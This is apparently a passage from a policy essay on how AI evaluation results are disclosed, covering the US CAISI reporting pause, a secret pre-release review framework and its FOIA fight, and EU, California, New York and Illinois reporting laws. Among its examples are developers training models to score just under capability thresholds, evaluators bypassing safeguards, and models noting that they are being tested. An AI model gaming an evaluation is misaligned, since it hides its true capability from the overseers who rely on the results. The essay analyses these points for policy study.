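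A general halt also removes the information in silence. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that an institute publishes 80% of its reports on safe models but only 40% of those on dangerous ones, because the latter contain more hazardous detail. If readers know that the institute tested a model and see no report, they should raise the chance of danger to:

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

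If the institute publishes nothing about any model, the estimate stays at 20%. These rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever an institute that had been more reluctant to publish bad results than good ones stops publishing.

The pause has continued. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why.

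### Reviews under secret criteria

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review system in which developers can give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of cyber ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, objected that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

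In August, a White House official told reporters that the framework for these reviews was complete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration had no plan to publish the framework. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term.

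CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose who took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". Under the executive order, the framework is not a licensing requirement, so Astra's release doesn't mean the government approved it.

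How much a review should reassure readers depends on what happens to models that do badly. If reviews led developers to hold back 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a reader who had put the chance that a model was dangerous at 20% should lower it to 2.7% when the model was released after review. If reviews never led developers to hold back a model, the reader's estimate should stay at 20%. The public cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

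Disclosure laws in the EU and several US states impose duties on developers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to seek records from the US government itself. On August 7, it asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal basis. It sued on September 1, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" because new models were already going through the process.

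According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government's first release came quickly, but nearly all of its 132 pages were redacted. The pages did confirm that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records.

On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in response. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did provide a Vaughn index, a list used in FOIA cases that describes each withheld record and the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out what was on it:

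| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and internal or privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | Internal or privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 in total | June 25 to September 17 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

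The first message on this list dates from five weeks before the framework, so the government was already clearing partners for early access while it was still writing the rules. This fits *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), which describes an informal process that summer, including a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models under an export control order. The index contains no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse that Protect Democracy had also asked about, so readers can't tell whether those terms exist in writing.

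The national security claim is hard to reconcile with earlier reporting. In August, The Next Web reported that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework. The government may have classified the framework later, or the report may have been wrong. The government also said it could not safely release any part of the seven pages, although officials had described the framework in general terms. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6.

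### Reasons for withholding

The best reason to withhold part of an evaluation is that publishing it would help an attacker, as GAO's prompts or instructions for NIST's 139 methods might. The AAIMES Network's paper, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote, recommends sending such details securely to the developer or to another trusted institute. Developers can then fix the weakness without the public learning how to exploit it. But this reason doesn't apply to everything in a report. For example, NIST could have published its finding about vague risk categories without helping an attacker.

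The Canadian paper recommends withholding a large proportion of a test set to keep the questions out of later models' training data, because developers can use even a partial release to generate similar questions for training. Evaluators can also use the hidden questions to check whether a model has learned the published answers. A score of 80% on the published questions and 60% on hidden ones of equal difficulty would suggest that it has. The need to protect test questions does not justify withholding scores.

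It is harder to judge whether the government should publish its thresholds. De Mooy argues that it could do so and keep its test methods classified, as it has long done with export controls. Companies could look up the encryption strength or processor speed that triggered a rule without knowing how officials assessed the technology. But an encryption key has a fixed length, whereas a developer that knew the threshold for a capability test might train its model to score just below it. Developers would find it harder to get around a public threshold for computing power in this way, which De Mooy also suggests.

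The risk of gaming doesn't justify keeping the whole framework from the public. The leading companies have already commented on a draft and agreed to the arrangement, so secrecy mostly disadvantages everyone else, including smaller developers that may not know whether the rules cover them.

Companies may also refuse early access if evaluators reveal their secrets. The government gave a similar reason for withholding the 28 messages, which it said drew on confidential customer lists. That is a reasonable basis for hiding customers' names, but it has little bearing on whether to withhold the general criteria for reviewing a model.

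### What evaluators should still report

The Canadian paper sets five minimum requirements. Evaluators should explain the purpose of the test and the use it is meant to represent, outline the method, identify the model and its settings, describe the limits and uncertainty of the results, and disclose potential conflicts of interest. Besides explaining how they built any dataset they withhold, they could supply invented examples. The US cases meet the first four requirements to very different degrees:

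| Requirement | GAO's tests | NIST's 2024 study | Reviews under the US framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and context | Two attack scenarios | Known through the press | Known only in general terms |
| Method | Outlined, without the prompts | Partly known through the press | Secret |
| Model and settings | Four named platforms, not matched to the detailed findings | Some systems known through the press | Unknown unless a company volunteers that it took part |
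| Limits and uncertainty | Too few trials for comparisons | Not published | Not published |

GAO's report shows that evaluators can withhold dangerous details and still give readers a fair idea of how far to trust the results. Leaving the platforms unnamed in the detailed findings is harder to justify as protection against attackers, but it discourages readers from comparing platforms on the basis of too few trials.

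The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its own guidance in July 2026. It asks evaluators to report their objectives, the uncertainty in their results, and how much reasoning effort they allowed the model. If a model writes that it thinks it is being tested, evaluators should also report that and discuss how it affects the results. AISI's "3 of 10" follows the guidance on uncertainty well enough, because readers can calculate an interval even if AISI doesn't give one.

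The network asks evaluators only to "document" other details, including whether the model's safeguards were on, how the evaluators bypassed them, and which company's servers ran the model. An institute could follow this guidance and still keep all of these details confidential. Readers would then be unable to tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from one that refused to answer.

The guidance also excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results. NIST's study and GAO's tests were both red-teaming, and a simulated cyberattack is a test of an agent, so none of them is clearly within its scope. The network notes, however, that many of its practices also apply to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) adds that agents will get particular attention in its future guidance.

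The network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their experiments and review a draft report before they start testing a model. It doesn't require them to publish the plan. If NIST had published one, readers could have noticed that a study was missing and asked for its results.

The Canadian paper's requirement on conflicts of interest may matter more for future US reports. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down its findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. If it starts publishing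 again, readers will need to know whether the White House can edit or block its reports, just as METR's readers needed to know that OpenAI could.

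## Disclosure rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

US officials could stop CAISI's public reports with an instruction, but developers of the most advanced models have less freedom to stay silent. The EU and California already require them to report on their evaluations, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Mandatory reporting helps most when readers can't tell whether a result was hidden or the test was never run. It also matters who receives the results. California's rules require disclosure to the public, while the EU's require it to regulators, as *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) points out.

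| | EU | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What they report about evaluations | Relevant results and methods in full | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement | As in California | As in California, plus an annual audit of compliance |
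| To whom | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | The public, except for risks from internal use | As in California | As in California |
| When | By the time the model goes on sale, with a possible short delay | At or before release | At or before release, from 2027 | At or before release, from 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What they may redact | Almost nothing in the AI Office's copy | Trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties | As in California | As in California, including in the audit report |
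| Maximum penalty for false or missing statements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The EU: a full report for the regulator

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply, and a provider can instead show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

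The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

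Before selling such a model in the EU, a signatory must assess at least four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It then gives a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. The report contains the relevant evaluation results and explains how the signatory elicited the model's abilities, scored the answers and compared them with human baselines.

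The model report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random selection stops a provider from showing only its best transcripts, but five samples reveal only common faults. If half of a test's tasks were broken, as on τ-Bench Airline, five samples would include at least one broken task 97% of the time. If a tenth were broken, that would fall to 41%.

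The provider can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. The full report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a provider acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full one. The AI Office must handle what it receives under the Act's confidentiality rules.

The public is entitled to much less. A signatory must publish a summary of its model report only if, and to the extent that, doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can leave out sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws on the Code, likewise commits them to public summaries only "as necessary". The provider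 makes the first judgment about whether a summary is necessary, so readers can infer little about the results from a missing one.

The Code is stricter about outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic risk unless it is already proven comparably safe or they could not secure an evaluator despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. Their findings go to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't require the provider to publish them in full.

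### California: a summary for everyone

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For smaller companies, the report contains basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

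A large developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. Its transparency report must summarise the assessments it carried out under that framework, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law doesn't require any outside involvement, so a developer could comply by saying there was none. If evaluators did take part, the law doesn't expressly require the developer to name them, describe their access or disclose that it could block their report.

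SB 53 also sets no minimum level of detail for a summary. OpenAI's single paragraph on METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably satisfy the rule on third parties, even though it left out all three time horizons. The law does not mention sample questions, elicitation or human baselines, which STREAM recommends reporting. It encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures.

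California's rules also cover a narrow range of risks. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Harm from information already public in a similar form does not count. A test of political persuasion, which falls under manipulation in the EU, would usually be outside California's rules.

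When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the redacted text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that the developer removed two paragraphs on elicitation to protect public safety, but not whether those paragraphs weaken the report's conclusion. METR's redaction summary statements address that question. The duty also doesn't cover results that the developer left out of its summary.

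Under these rules, the public gets no assessment of models that a company uses internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Reports of critical safety incidents, which developers must file within 15 days, are also exempt.

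### New York and Illinois: the same core, with one large addition

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments, signed in March 2026, as bringing the act into line with California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

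The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) now matches California's rules on transparency reports and redactions almost word for word. One difference is that New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) also shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to 72 hours and exempts these reports and assessments of internal use from public-records requests.

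The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider and add reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could, for example, ask for the number of runs or the elicitation methods behind a result without waiting for another law. It must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Readers will then be able to look for a transparency report from each company on the list.

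Illinois adopted much of the same text in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, still widely known as SB 315. The state will also publish a list of registered developers, and the act requires summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable. A database such as Evaluation Cards could then import the summaries automatically, but the act doesn't specify any fields, so a file containing one vague paragraph might comply.

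Illinois's main addition is an annual audit requirement, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) calls the first of its kind. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new auditing profession time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law does not require them. New York also dropped a proposed audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

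From January 1, 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer can pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. These audits are still narrower than the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend, which remain voluntary.

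The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. The public should see whether the developer substantially complied, any important failures and the reasons for them, an assessment of its internal controls, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. The report must also name the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest. The auditor's working papers will stay private, and the law doesn't require the auditor to say whether the redactions matter.

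Even Illinois officials may not see the full report. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and the version they can request may also be redacted. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from public-records requests, which suggests that officials will sometimes have one. In the EU, the AI Office gets the developer's own report without ordinary commercial redactions.

The audit covers compliance with the disclosure rules, not whether the model is safe or the tests were good.

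### One unfavourable result under each set of rules

The invented model discussed earlier scored 47.3% on a biology test under standard elicitation and 63.7% under stronger elicitation. A score below 60% would rule out a dangerous capability. If the developer ran more tests after seeing the higher score, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and released the model, none of the four regimes would guarantee that the public ever saw the 63.7% score.

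In the EU, the AI Office should see the developer's evaluation results and the method behind them. A public summary, if there is one, needs only a high-level description of the results, so the developer could simply write that it had assessed biological risk and found it acceptable.

In California, the public should learn that the developer assessed the risk and what it found, but might not see the higher score. If researchers tried the stronger setup out of curiosity, the developer could argue that the run was not part of an assessment under its framework and that it had no duty to report it. If the run was part of such an assessment, the developer would still decide how much detail to include in its summary. If the developer had kept the model for its own staff, any summary would have gone to the state in confidence.

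The answer for New York will be the same in 2027 unless the state's new office requires more. In Illinois, the auditor might find that the developer should have reported the score, and would then have to describe the failure in the audit report. But the public might not read about it until many months after the release, and the developer could redact the score. If the auditor decided that the omission was lawful, the audit report might not mention it.

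An employee could also report the concealment. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report that they reasonably believe their company has broken the disclosure law or poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to recipients including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Neither state lists outside evaluators as recipients, so these provisions would not clearly cover an employee who told METR about the 63.7%. A report to the state would be exempt from public-records requests.

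### Publishing and not misleading

The three state laws contain two separate duties. One requires certain information in a published report. The other bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. That ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it could apply to a launch announcement or an interview. In the example, the two duties lead to different answers:

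| What the developer publishes | Duty to publish | Duty not to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores and the later tests | Met | Met |
| "The model scored 47.3%, below our 60% threshold" | Uncertain, because the law doesn't define a summary | Probably broken, since readers would wrongly conclude that the test had ruled out the danger |
| Nothing about the test, which was part of an assessment under the framework | Probably broken | Probably met, unless the rest of the report implies that every result was reassuring |
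| Nothing about the test, which was outside the framework | Does not apply | As above |

A ban on misleading statements therefore does little to stop a developer from staying silent, and requiring it to publish does little to prevent a selective summary. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that honestly believed the 63.7% figure came from an unrealistic setup might rely on this exemption.

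The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, but the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large ones. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore break the ban without facing a civil penalty.

These maximum fines are small for a large company. For one with annual revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum of 3% would be $600 million, and California's maximum for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's power to fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information covers their answers to the Commission's requests for information. It is not a general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks.

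### What companies have published, and a dispute

California's SB 53 lets a developer use its system card as the transparency report. Cards such as those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both published after the law took effect, can therefore serve both purposes. Anthropic also published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before it took effect. The EU's full model reports are confidential, so outsiders can't read one to check whether a provider has complied.

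Public documents made an early dispute in California possible. Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done this by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that the company had released the model without them.

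OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI's tests had not shown that ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

Readers could compare the framework with the system card and judge what the wording meant. They could not determine whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, because OpenAI had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Only California's Attorney General can sue a company for the law's civil penalties.

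The United States has no comparable federal law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

### Objections to compulsory reporting

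Critics of disclosure laws argue that a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. The five-level example from disclosure theory shows how this could happen. When half of developers had no result, those at levels 4 and 5 stayed silent and got an estimate of 3.43. Before testing, a developer could therefore expect readers' estimate to average:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 3.43 + 3.43) / 5 ≈ 2.57

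Testing therefore improved its expected position by 0.86. If every developer with a result must publish it, and readers trust that they all do, readers will conclude that a silent developer has no result and put it at the average level, 3. A developer that runs the test can also expect an average of 3, so testing no longer improves its expected position, but it still has to pay for the test.

Lawmakers can avoid this problem by requiring developers to run tests as well as report the results, as the EU Code does. The state laws require testing only indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, but it writes the framework itself and could promise fewer tests. If it materially changed the framework, it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would at least alert readers.

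Paperwork can also take staff away from safety work. During the drafting of the EU Code, industry objected that the proposed six-monthly reports would make safety engineers produce redundant documents. The final Code requires providers to review their frameworks at least every 12 months and lets them reuse earlier risk assessments that still apply. This answers much of the objection, but a full report for every major release is still a lot of work.

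The complaint about formulaic text is harder to answer, because a ban on misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to cut anything specific enough to be wrong, and the state laws allow vague summaries. A company could reuse the sentence "our assessments did not identify an unacceptable risk" for every model. That sentence would still have some value, because a developer that knew it was false could face a penalty. More specific requirements would be more useful, and New York's office has the power to write them.

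Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law lacks adequate verification. The advocacy group expects California to be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases without a strong requirement for outside checks. It quotes a report commissioned by California's governor, which used the tobacco industry to show that companies can distort public understanding even when contrary evidence exists. Illinois's audits partly meet this objection because an outside auditor will compare the published summaries with the company's records. However, the auditor does not have to rerun any tests and could miss a false score that also appears in those records.
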